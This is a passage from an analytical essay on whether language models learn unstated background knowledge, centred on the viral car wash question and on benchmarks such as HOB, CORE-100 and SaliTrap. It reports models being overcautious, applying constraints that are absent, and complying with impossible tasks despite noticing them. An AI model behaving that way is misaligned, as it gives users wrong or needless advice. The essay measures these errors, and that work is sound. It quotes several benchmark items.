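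The argument is incomplete because much of the background leaves traces in text without being stated. Few writers say that people breathe all the time, but characters in novels hold their breath under water and come up gasping. A network that learns to finish Penny's remark about Jack's kite has learned something from what she takes for granted. People also state the obvious when they teach small children, write manuals or complain that something went wrong.

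In 2020, Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi tested whether language models of that time used such traces. The models were better than raw word counts at estimating the plausibility of common but unmentioned actions. But they overstated the likelihood of very rare events even more than the text did. Reporting bias therefore makes the background harder, but not impossible, to learn from text.

Models have grown much larger since these studies, and the norm ratings suggest that they now learn much that people rarely write down, such as how inappropriate it is to laugh in a job interview. But the models' mistake about reading in church may come from reporting bias, since a writer would seldom mention that people singing a hymn were reading the words.

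### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a more radical argument in 2020, according to which even unlimited text would not be enough.

1. To know what an expression means is to know how it relates to something outside language, above all to what speakers use it to communicate.
2. Text contains only the expressions, which Bender and Koller call form.
3. Nobody can work out the relation from form alone.
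4. A system trained only on text therefore cannot learn what the text means.

They supported the third step with a story. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, talk over an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it's brilliant at statistics. After listening long enough, it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. The octopus handles small talk well. The other islander then invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one, and the octopus can only congratulate her. When a bear attacks and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

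*The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey by Millière and Buckner (2026), covers the main replies from philosophers. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about, because they learned the words from others who used them to refer to those things. If a model counts as part of the same community of speakers, its words may refer in the same way. This reply does not show that the octopus could help the islander, since the octopus could refer to bears and still have no useful advice about them.

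Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue instead that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, though nobody can point to either. This reply helps more, because the islander mostly needs to know how sticks, bears and weapons are related. Millière and Buckner object that statistical relations between words may not be the inferential relations the theory requires. The theory originally tied those relations to perception and action as well.

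Experiments can test how much a system can learn about the world from form alone. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. Although the network had never been given a picture or description of a board, researchers could read the state of each square from its internal activity. When they altered that activity as if a piece had been flipped, the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board. However, a list of Othello moves contains everything that determines the position. Later studies also found that the network relied on many local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent method for working out the board.

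Colour is a harder case, because text contains little information about how colours look. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues studied 330 standard colour chips that 51 English speakers had named. They placed the colours in a space called CIELAB, where the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. They then checked whether the distances between language models' vectors for colour words corresponded to the distances in CIELAB. The correspondence was statistically significant, and it was closer for warm colours than for cool ones. It depended partly on which phrases the colour words occur in and how they are used there. A network can thus learn from text alone that orange is more like red than like blue.

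In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a model could connect such a structure to something outside ordinary language. They drew small grids in text characters, with one cell marked, and gave the model about twenty examples labelled with direction words such as "left". They then tested it on related words missing from the examples, such as "right". They ran the test on several versions of GPT-2, the largest with 1.5 billion weights, and on GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The small models mostly failed, while GPT-3 got some of the untaught words right. GPT-3 could also handle a rotation of the whole scheme, which preserved the relations between the words, but not a random assignment of the words. Its success therefore depended on the relations between directions, which it had learned from text, and a few examples were then enough to connect several words to positions on the grid.

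These results count against the claim that form reveals nothing about what it describes. They fall short of showing that models understand text as people do, but Bender and Koller's conclusion was about what is possible at all. The octopus is also at a disadvantage that language models do not share, since two people's chat over a cable contains far less about sticks and bears than the web does. (A chatbot's good answer to the bear question would prove little today, because the question has been online since 2020.)

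A more recent version of the objection draws on Martin Heidegger, the philosopher who most influenced Dreyfus. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that a language model's tokens refer only to other tokens, and that the model lacks the sense of time, mood and concern that steadies human understanding. One of their examples is a prompt with the false premise that Aristotle learned about celestial motion from Galileo, who lived some nineteen centuries after him. A model may elaborate on this premise instead of correcting it. They concede that current models are less likely to make this mistake, but attribute the improvement to later training and other safeguards that only mask the limit. This makes their claim hard to test, because they treat wrong answers as evidence of the limit but don't count right answers against it.

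### Skill that is in the body

In a 2022 essay, Browning and LeCun argued that language itself limits what a system can learn from text. They described language as a highly compressed way of passing on information, which works because listeners fill in the rest from their own experience of the world. Much of that experience consists of skills and perceptions that nobody stores as sentences. A system trained on language alone lacks this experience, so they expected its understanding to stay shallow however much text it processed.

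The Dreyfus brothers argued that when people read a description of a conversation or a hammering job and say what they would do, their answers are unreliable and change with the wording of the description. If they are right, text leaves out most of people's practical skill and describes some of it inaccurately.

Neither point shows that a model must give bad answers, since someone who has never used a ladder can know that it needs firm ground. But some answers seem to depend on bodily experience. A person deciding whether a friend with a sore back can carry a suitcase on the stairs will probably think of how it feels to lift one.

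Qihui Xu and colleagues measured how much the lack of a body affects what language models say about words. Their 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* compared ratings from models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with human ratings of about 4,442 concepts. The human ratings came from two existing surveys, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. Some ratings had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant or exciting a concept is. Others measured how strongly people experience the concept through each sense, or through actions of a body part such as the hand or foot.

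The models agreed with people most on ratings that had little to do with the senses, less on sensory ratings, and least on ratings of bodily action. Browning and LeCun's argument predicts this order, but reporting bias would also contribute to it, since people seldom write about how they move their feet. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual ratings. Image training is not the only difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but a general improvement alone would not explain why the gains were in vision. The study did not test practical advice, so it does not show how often weak knowledge of the senses and bodily action leads to a bad answer.

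### What counts as similar

In his objection to neural networks, Dreyfus grants that examples can convey know-how but asks what a network will do with a case that isn't among them. He and his brother give roughly the following argument in both 1992 works.

1. An intelligent network must generalise. After enough examples, it should respond to further cases of the same type in the same way.
2. The examples do not settle what counts as the same type, because any set of cases is similar in countless ways.
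3. Networks that agree on every training case can therefore differ completely on new ones, depending on such details as their starting weights.
4. People generalise alike because they have similar brains and bodies and grow up in a shared culture.
5. A designer can restrict the generalisations a network is able to make, but it then has only the intelligence that the designer built in for that setting.
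6. A network will therefore generalise as people do only if it resembles them in structure and upbringing.

One of his examples was symmetry. Because of the bodies they have, people normally see a thing and its mirror image as alike. They would call a system stupid if it treated mirror images as different but grouped together everything with a patch of red on it, even though the system would not be making a logical mistake.

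Dreyfus also told a story, which he and his brother called a legend, about an army project to train a network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network correctly sorted the training photographs and others from the same sets that it had not trained on, but it failed on a fresh batch. The original photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. There are documented cases like this. Budding describes an image classifier, studied by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019, that recognised horses by a watermark on the horse pictures. Researchers call a feature a shortcut when it goes with the right answer in the training or test data but is not what makes the answer right.

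If the objection is right, a network that relies on a shortcut should do well on new cases from the same source as its training cases, where the shortcut still works. It should fail when the shortcut and the right feature give different answers, even if the change looks trivial to a person. Because nothing in the network detects the difference, it should also give wrong answers as readily as right ones. If a network had instead learned too little, its errors would be more likely to increase gradually, on questions that people also find harder. Experiments with altered questions and unfamiliar tasks can distinguish these patterns.

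The premise that networks lack a human upbringing was more plausible in 1992 than it is now. The networks that the brothers discussed learned from thousands of cases with a few possible labels, and labels such as "tank" and "no tank" are consistent with many ways of sorting the cases. A language model's training text often contains trillions of words, and in nearly every sentence somebody has grouped things as people do, by calling two objects chairs or two remarks rude. The colour study is a small example of a network learning a human sense of similarity from text. People may owe that sense to their eyes, but the network could learn some of it from their writing.

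The claim that separately trained networks generalise in completely different ways has also held up poorly. Dreyfus could cite NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to read text aloud, because researchers had found no consistent higher-level features across training runs with different starting weights. In the 2025 norm study, models from three companies tended to misjudge the same situations in the same direction. But this agreement doesn't mean that models generalise as people do, because companies train on much of the same text and their models may all learn the same shortcuts from it.

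### Training on more than text

Many leading chatbots now train on images as well as text, and the images supply some of what writers leave out. Paik and colleagues found that models with visual training were less affected by reporting bias about colour, which is consistent with the later results on vision-related ratings. But training on images doesn't give a model the experience of lifting something or being burned.

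Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training a network to predict the next token gives its internal states only the function of tracking text. They argue that in post-training, developers reward answers that people prefer partly for their accuracy, and so select for internal states that track the world. Millière and Buckner point out that, on this argument, neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for representing the world. The argument depends on raters preferring accurate answers, because when they prefer a plausible falsehood, training selects for whatever pleases them instead.

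Dreyfus had discussed reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts according to a score. He was impressed by a backgammon program that reached the level of a good human tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. He thought the approach was a small step in the right direction, because the system learns from consequences without a teacher who knows the right move. But he worried about where the score would come from. The rules of backgammon supply it, but everyday life has no rule for scoring each step. People don't need one, because their needs and emotions give them a direct sense of what is appropriate.

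Human raters can partly get around this, because they can judge answers without anyone having to write the rule. Automatic checks guide much of the training of reasoning models and suit mathematics and programming, where a result is correct or a program runs, but they seldom work for everyday advice. A rater who scores an answer about getting a car washed will usually judge it by reading it, without testing the advice.

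## The car wash question and other unstated constraints

In February 2026, a question of this sort spread across social media. A Mastodon user named Kévin told four chatbots, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away," and asked whether he should walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that all four, Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, told him to walk. The question contains a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that an action must meet to achieve its goal. Here, the car has to be at the car wash, and walking would leave it behind.

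Opper, a company that gives its customers access to many models through one service, soon tested 53 of them on the question. According to Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, each model received no other instructions, had to choose between "drive" and "walk", and had to fill in a field with its reasoning. A summary on daily.dev, a news site for software developers, lists the results. On a single run, 11 of the 53 models answered "drive". Wunderlich then ran the question ten times on every model, and only five answered "drive" every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). GPT-5 did so seven times.

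Opper also had a polling firm put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% of them said "drive". Some of the others may have answered carelessly, but Wunderlich's own figures don't quite support his claim that any human instinctively knows the answer. People still did better than 48 of the 53 models, though the gap is smaller than you would expect from the jokes about the question.

The list of five also oddly includes Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model that seems unlikely to be better than GPT-5 at working out what a car wash requires. It may have answered "drive" for some other reason. By now, a model may also have been exposed to the question before. In a later poll by Opper, Sonar Pro answered correctly and cited the car wash test itself, including an account of how other models get it wrong.

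### Why a right answer is ambiguous

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest study of the question. Its starting point is that a model can say "drive" for two different reasons. The answer may depend on the car needing to be there, or the model may have learned that driving is the safe recommendation whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive. The car wash question can't distinguish between these possibilities, and neither can any number of similar questions if the constraint applies in all of them.

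Li and colleagues therefore pair each question with one that lacks the constraint. In the car wash example, the person wants to buy a gift card at the same car wash, 50 metres away. A model whose answer depends on the constraint should switch to "walk", while a model that always gives the cautious answer will still answer "drive". This test applies the behavioural criterion, which requires the answer to change when the relevant unstated fact changes.

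The scoring uses two probabilities. Let *p*A be the probability that a model chooses the action the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and *p*R the probability that it chooses the same action after an edit has removed the constraint. Selectivity is the difference between them:

*S* = *p*A − *p*R

Li and colleagues also give a balanced score, the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions:

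½ [*p*A + (1 − *p*R)] = (1 + *S*)/2

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.6 had a *p*A of 1.00 and a *p*R of 0.18. It never missed a constraint, but in 18% of the trials without one it behaved as though there were one. Its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced score is 0.91. A program that prints "drive" whatever the question has a *p*A and a *p*R of 1.00, so its selectivity is 0 and its balanced score is 0.50, the same as for a coin toss. Both would score 100% on a test made up only of questions like the original.

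The same algebra shows when such a test is misleading. Subtracting the balanced score from *p*A leaves

½ [*p*R − (1 − *p*A)],

which is half the difference between the rate at which the model applies absent constraints and the rate at which it misses real ones. For Claude Opus 4.6 this comes to 0.09. A one-sided test flatters any model that is overcautious more often than it is careless.

Selectivity counts the two errors equally because both matter when testing whether the model's choice depends on the unstated fact. In practice, their consequences differ a good deal: someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, while someone who walks to get a car washed arrives without the car. A user might therefore reasonably prefer an overcautious adviser.

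### How distance affects the answer

Li and colleagues first examined seven open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. With such a model, researchers can read off the probability of each possible next word instead of sampling answers. They gave each model a car wash question and computed

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive),

which is positive when the model favours walking. They then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

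In all seven models, the car wash curve had nearly the same shape as the coffee curve (correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.97) but lay lower. The need to bring the car made driving more likely by a roughly constant amount, but the models' preference still depended on distance. If the constraint alone had determined the answer, *s* would have been flat and below zero at every distance, which was not the case for any model.

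Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, shows how this produces the wrong answer. At 10 metres, its score in favour of walking was +26.7 for coffee and +12.8 for the car wash. The purpose of the trip had a large effect, but the short distance easily outweighed it. Six of the seven models favoured walking at 100 metres in all six wordings of the question. They switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, so they would pass the test at longer distances, but mostly because the walk was long.

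The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in every wording. Its car wash curve sloped like the others, but it had little preference for walking to begin with, scoring only +0.9 for a coffee shop 10 metres away, so the constraint's modest effect was enough to make it favour driving. But it was right only 31.7% of the time on a wider set of questions in which some object has to be at the destination.

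The researchers read the probabilities at the point where the model had to answer, without letting it write anything first, so they missed whatever a reasoning model might have worked out in intermediate steps. They repeated the test with a car that needs petrol and one that needs a new tyre, and the curves matched again. But the tyre question is a poor one, because the official answer is to drive the car 80 metres to the shop on a flat tyre, which the same team's longer test lists as an example of a violated precondition.

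A model's curve can also slope without the model making an error. When the researchers varied how far someone had to take a heavy purchase home, the curves sloped in much the same way, but the constraint affected the models so strongly that four of six chose correctly at every distance. A person might likewise feel surer about driving as the distance grows. The problem in the car wash question is that the constraint has too little influence on most of these models at short distances.

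### Which constraints models miss

To find out how common the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote a set of 500 prompts called the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). Each scenario combines a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with one of five kinds of hidden constraint. They ran 14 models ten times on each prompt and had another language model grade the answers. Two people who regraded a sample agreed with its grades about 90% of the time. The table gives the average accuracy on the 142 basic prompts in which a constraint applies.

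| Kind of constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure | The shop is closed at that hour | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station does not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | A person on foot cannot carry a sofa | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre is not fit to drive | 93.3% |

Models therefore handle most unstated constraints fairly well, but the car wash question involves presence, the worst category for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 answered 60.6% of the presence questions correctly, compared with 99.4% of the capability questions. Reporting bias may be one reason, since people probably complain about heavy sofas and closed shops more often than they mention taking the car to the car wash. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

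Accuracy also depended on the strength of the cue. Nineteen scenarios came in three versions, with the car wash, for example, 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strongest cue, 76.1% with the middle one and 84.3% with the weakest. This matches the distance curves, and these models were free to answer at length.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), a smaller collection, gives similar results. It has 100 short questions, five in each of 20 categories. One asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore to get a boat repaired. Another asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the solution or call the provider. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking (a setting in which it reasons at length before answering), got 80.3% right. GPT-4o, from 2024, got 39.7%. Questions like the one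 about the boat, which depend on an object being present, tied for the hardest category, with an average score of 40%.

The finer results in BrainBench are less reliable. Tang reports ten runs per question, but the totals are 300 answers per model, which works out to three runs and 15 answers per category. Tang reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6.7 percentage points lower on the presence questions with extended thinking, a difference of one answer. Tang also describes the questions as trivially easy for people but did not test them on anyone, and the result of Opper's poll makes that claim hard to accept without evidence.

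Results for the same model vary considerably between these tests. Claude Opus 4.6 was right ten times out of ten in Opper's test, on 80.6% of the presence questions in HOB and on 73% of those in BrainBench. The tests differ in both questions and format, so this comparison cannot isolate a cause. Opper made the model choose between two words and fill in a field with its reasoning, while the other two accepted free-form replies.

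HOB includes rewritten prompts without the constraint, and average accuracy on these fell to 73.9%. This suggests that some of the right answers came from caution. Li and colleagues don't rely on the figure, because the rewriting changed too much besides the constraint. The gift card version, for instance, also mentions a friend's birthday and drops a road trip. Of 100 rewrites they checked, only four were close enough to the originals to count as minimal pairs.

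### One hundred minimal pairs

They built a second test, CORE-100, to fix this. It has 100 scenarios, each in a version with a hidden constraint and a version without. The two versions differ by a small edit, such as changing "couch" to "lamp" in a question about how to transport an item, and their lengths differ by a quarter of a word on average. The model has to name one of two labelled options. A simple program reads the choice, so no other model has to grade it.

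Li and colleagues showed in a side experiment that this precaution matters. They had GPT-5.4 grade some of the answers. When its instructions described the constraint from the original version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the unconstrained version as wrong. Without that description, it made no mistakes on any version. A grader told about a constraint can apply it where it does not belong, as the models being graded do.

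The team drafted 141 candidate scenarios with the help of a language model, and for each version, five raters chose the action they preferred. A scenario qualified only if at least four of the five agreed on each version, the edit reversed their choice, and two auditors agreed that the edit had changed only the intended fact. The team finalized each batch before showing any of it to the models under test.

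They then ran ten models in July 2026, with seven samples for each prompt. The last row of the table shows the results for a program that always picks the option the constraint requires.

| Model | *p*A | *p*R | Selectivity | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
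| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Always cautious | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.500 |

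All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones, so the usual kind of test would have overstated their competence. It would also have ranked them differently. Claude Opus 4.6 is first on *p*A but fourth on the balanced score, while DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second. Still, most of the selectivity values are far from zero. When a single word removes an unstated constraint, the better models change their answers in more than four out of five scenarios, which a fixed preference for the cautious option cannot explain.

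DeepSeek V4 Pro even scored slightly above the human raters, though the difference is well within the margin of error. The human score is also too high, because it comes from the same raters whose agreement decided which scenarios to keep. Scenarios they disagreed on were dropped, so those disagreements couldn't lower their score. A new group of people answering the same 100 pairs would probably do somewhat worse. The gap between the models and ordinary people may therefore be smaller than in the table.

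The ten models were again weakest on presence. Their overall *p*A was 0.73 on the 16 presence scenarios and between 0.92 and 1.00 on the other kinds. When the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, only 46% of answers were "drive". Scores on the presence scenarios varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 96% of the time, GPT-5.4 47% and Llama 4 Scout 28%. By Li and colleagues' own figures, four of the ten models had nearly solved this half of the car wash problem, although they write that frontier models have not solved it.

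Some of those four may have trained on discussions of the viral question. Pairing each scenario with a version that lacks the constraint partly guards against this, because a model that had only learned to say "drive" in such cases would say it in both versions. The ten models did so no more often on presence scenarios than on others.

CORE-100 also tests whether models can use the constraint when the prompt states it. A third version of each scenario adds a clause stating the missing fact, such as that the couch is far too heavy to carry. A fourth version instead adds an irrelevant clause of the same length, about the couch's light grey cover. The irrelevant clause made almost no difference, while the informative one raised the accuracy of Llama 4 Scout from about 0.80 to 0.97 and that of GPT-OSS-120B from 0.87 to 0.98. These models could draw the right conclusion from the fact, but they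 often failed to use it when the prompt left it out.

### Tasks that cannot be done

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 questions about impossible tasks, each with numbers that suggest a calculation. In one, a worker must carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, up to 8 kilograms at a time, and the user asks how many trips it will take. In another, the user wants to pay at a supermarket with amusement park tokens and asks how much change to expect. In a third, someone plans to study hard the day after tomorrow to improve the result of an exam that has already taken place.

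A model avoids a trap if it points out the impossibility early and declines to carry on. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided 54.8% of the traps, the most of the 12 models. GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%, and eight models avoided less than 30%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on CORE-100, avoided 14.4%.

The two tests require different kinds of response. In CORE-100, the model only has to pick the right one of two options. In SaliTrap, the user asks for a number or a plan, and the model has to reject the request without being offered that option, although much of its post-training rewarded it for being helpful.

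The scoring is also much stricter. SaliTrap counts a reply as a failure if it mentions the problem only after doing the calculation, or if it mentions the problem at once but does the calculation anyway. The published rates imply that DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned the impossibility in about 57% of its replies, but in most of those it did so late or went on to help with the task. A user who is told that sand will run straight out of the funnel, and is then given a count of the trips, has been served poorly but has still been warned about the problem.

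Wu and colleagues added a question to SaliTrap only after a strong model had failed it. If the model answered correctly, they had another model rewrite the question to hide the trap better, then tried again. They say that the benchmark exposes weaknesses and does not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 14.4% therefore means that it fails most questions of a kind designed to catch models like it. CORE-100, by contrast, kept scenarios on which people agreed, regardless of how models would answer.

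Wu and colleagues did not measure how people respond to these questions, which is a serious gap. The average question contains six numbers, and a tired reader might start adding up the costs too. Some of the questions also seem to have good answers that would be penalised in the scoring. One asks for the most economical way to navigate on an expedition in an area where magnetic interference disables compasses. A helpful reply would explain why compasses are useless there and suggest following landmarks on a map. But under the grader's instructions, a reply that notices the trap and goes on to plan at length counts as a failure.

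Wu and colleagues found that models fell into traps more often in questions with more numbers. But they compared different questions, and those with more numbers may have been harder in other ways. HOB gives better evidence about distracting cues because it varied the cue within the same scenario.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge. They took replies in which a model had mentioned the impossibility early but complied anyway, and asked the same model again in three ways. They hinted that the task might not be feasible, said outright that the question was a trap, or removed the story and numbers and asked only about the physical or practical claim. They did this with GLM-5.1, Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and a version of Claude. When asked only about the claim, the models gave a correct and reasoned answer in 90% to 97% of cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that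 the framing of the task suppresses knowledge that the models have.

This is convincing for the replies they tested, but those were the easiest cases. A model that has just written that a funnel cannot hold sand obviously has that information in some form. The researchers did not ask again about the replies in which the model never mentioned the problem, and for DeepSeek V4 Pro these were more than 40% of the total. Their summary that the bias is a failure "of elicitation, not competence" goes beyond this evidence. It could still be right, since the extra clause in CORE-100 shows that models can use a constraint they had missed. But there the researchers supplied the fact, which removes the hardest part of the problem.

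One of their headline figures is that GLM-5.1 complied 86% of the time even after recognising the trap, but the calculation leaves out every reply that recognised the trap and refused. Including those replies lowers the rate to about 56%, which is still high.

### Prompts that seem to help

If models have the knowledge but fail to use it, a better prompt might fix the problem. Jo tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the car wash 100 metres away, running each prompt 20 times. With no instructions, the model never said "drive", and telling it that it was an expert adviser didn't change that. Jo then told it to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order. People use this scheme, called STAR, to prepare for job interviews. With this prompt, the model said "drive" in 17 of 20 runs.

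Supplying facts helped much less. When the prompt gave the user's name, the model of her car and its location in the driveway, the language model said "drive" in only 6 of 20 runs. Jo attributes STAR's success to making the model write down the goal before it reaches a conclusion. Once the model has written down a goal that includes the car, "drive" is the natural continuation. In all 17 successful runs with STAR, the task line described getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it was about the person.

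*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a follow-up, supports this explanation and shows that the remedy is fragile. With the short STAR prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "drive" in 100 of 100 runs. Jo then placed the same STAR instructions inside the prompt of a real product, an interview coach with more than 60 lines of other rules, and the model answered "drive" in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. One of the other rules was to lead with specifics. One reply from the product began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, concluded that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

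Reasoning before answering doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, by the newsletter writer chorrocks, describes a run in which DeepSeek R1 concluded in its intermediate steps that driving was right, then treated the question as a riddle and answered walking. This is a single run, but it shows that a model can write down the relevant fact and still give an answer that conflicts with it.

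Jo tested only the question in which driving is right. The STAR prompt may have made the model's answer depend on whether the errand needs the car, or it may have made "drive" more likely for any errand. The observations about the task line favour the first explanation. Twenty runs in which the errand was to buy a gift card, which doesn't require the car, would have settled the question.

Li and colleagues ran this kind of check on four models with CORE-100. They tried three general prompts, which asked the model to think step by step, list the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed, or break the goal into steps. Asking DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its selectivity by 0.04, the only statistically reliable gain among the 12 combinations of prompt and model. Six of the 12 estimated changes were negative.

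A fourth prompt told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. It barely changed DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the constrained versions, so a test using only those versions would have shown no harm. But on the versions without a constraint, the model chose the cautious option 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

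Overall averages can mislead in the opposite direction. On HOB, the prompt to list conditions raised Llama 4 Scout's total score from 51.2% to 57.8%, counting only questions it got right all ten times. The whole gain came from questions without a constraint. On questions with a constraint, which the prompt was supposed to help with, the score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

The case against prompts is weaker for GPT-5.4. Listing conditions raised its total HOB score by 9 points. The model improved by more than 10 points on both kinds of question, with and without a constraint, so a paired score on HOB would also have risen. Li and colleagues present this as a fix that disappears under paired scoring, because the same prompt lowered the model's selectivity on CORE-100 by 0.04. They acknowledge that the two tests differ in too many ways to say what caused the disagreement.

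One of those differences could matter a great deal: CORE-100 requires the answer on the first line of the reply. A prompt that says to list conditions before answering conflicts with that format, unless the model reasons in a separate stage first. Jo's follow-up found that STAR failed because the conclusion came first. The CORE-100 results may therefore underestimate how well these prompts work when a model can reason before answering. Nobody has yet run STAR itself on paired questions.

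Wu and colleagues claim the largest improvements. Telling the models to check first whether the task is physically possible raised GLM-5.1's avoidance rate on SaliTrap from 26% to 57% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13% to 43%. But every task in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that simply became more likely to reject any request would also improve. A proper test would also include matching feasible tasks, with a bucket in place of the funnel, to see whether the model still calculates the number of trips.

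## What brittleness is and how it is measured

Models do better on questions like the car wash one when the destination is farther away, though the car has to be there either way. This looks like mild brittleness, since the change should not trouble a competent person. To establish brittleness, researchers have to measure both how much the models' performance drops and how well people cope with the same change. They have measured the drop much more thoroughly than they have measured how people cope.

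### Low accuracy, luck and sabotage

Brittleness is a difference between scores, so a low score alone is not evidence of it. A model that gets 30% of questions right both before and after they are reworded is weak but not brittle. If another model's score falls from 95% to 70%, that model is brittle, even though it still does much better than the first. But if people's scores fall as far as the model's, the change has made the questions harder.

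A model's answers also vary even when the prompt stays the same. In Opper's test, GPT-5 answered the car wash question with "drive" in seven runs out of ten. If 70% is its true rate, two runs of the same question will give different answers with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. An experimenter who asked the question once in the original wording and once in a new wording would therefore see the answer change 42% of the time, even if the wording had no effect.

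Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this run-to-run variation from variation due to the choice of test questions. Suppose two models get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. Another 100 questions of the same kind could easily move either score by five, so the gap means little, even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models must typically differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over several runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang found that run-to-run variation is usually the larger source of noise in question-by-question comparisons. Wang compared models, but the same reasoning applies to comparing two wordings of a question.

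Brittleness also differs from vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered so that a model's answer changes although the right answer does not. Attackers usually find these by searching for whatever makes a particular model fail. Such inputs matter for security, but one failure after thousands of attempts reveals little about how the model handles ordinary questions. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that experts write altered questions without consulting a model, because otherwise the test reflects that model's quirks. SaliTrap lies somewhere in between, since its language is ordinary but its failures are hand-picked.

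### Distribution shift

The same problem arises when a model meets a new population of cases. Let *x* be an input and *y* the right answer to it. The cases in training have a probability distribution *p*(*x*, *y*), and the cases that the model meets later have a distribution *q*(*x*, *y*). Distribution shift means that *p* and *q* differ. A review, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), classifies shifts by comparing these distributions. Each can be factored as

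*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*),

where *p*(*x*) describes which inputs occur and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the rule linking inputs to answers.

In covariate shift, only the inputs change. If a model trained on questions in American English is used in Britain, the questions will mention lorries and flats instead of trucks and apartments, but the right answers stay the same. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a standard remedy, weighting each training case by *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), so that a case three times as common in use as in training counts three times as much. This can't help with a kind of case that never occurred in training, because there are no examples to reweight.

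The rule itself can also change. The answer to "Which side of the road should I keep to?" is the right in Boston and the left in London. A model that learned the rule perfectly from drivers in Boston will get the same question wrong every time in London. Dreyfus's example of the 1973 oil crisis was of this kind, since old lessons stopped applying after it.

The London driver's question has a different answer because of a fact that it leaves out. If *b* stands for the background,

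*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *x*, *b*) *p*(*b* | *x*),

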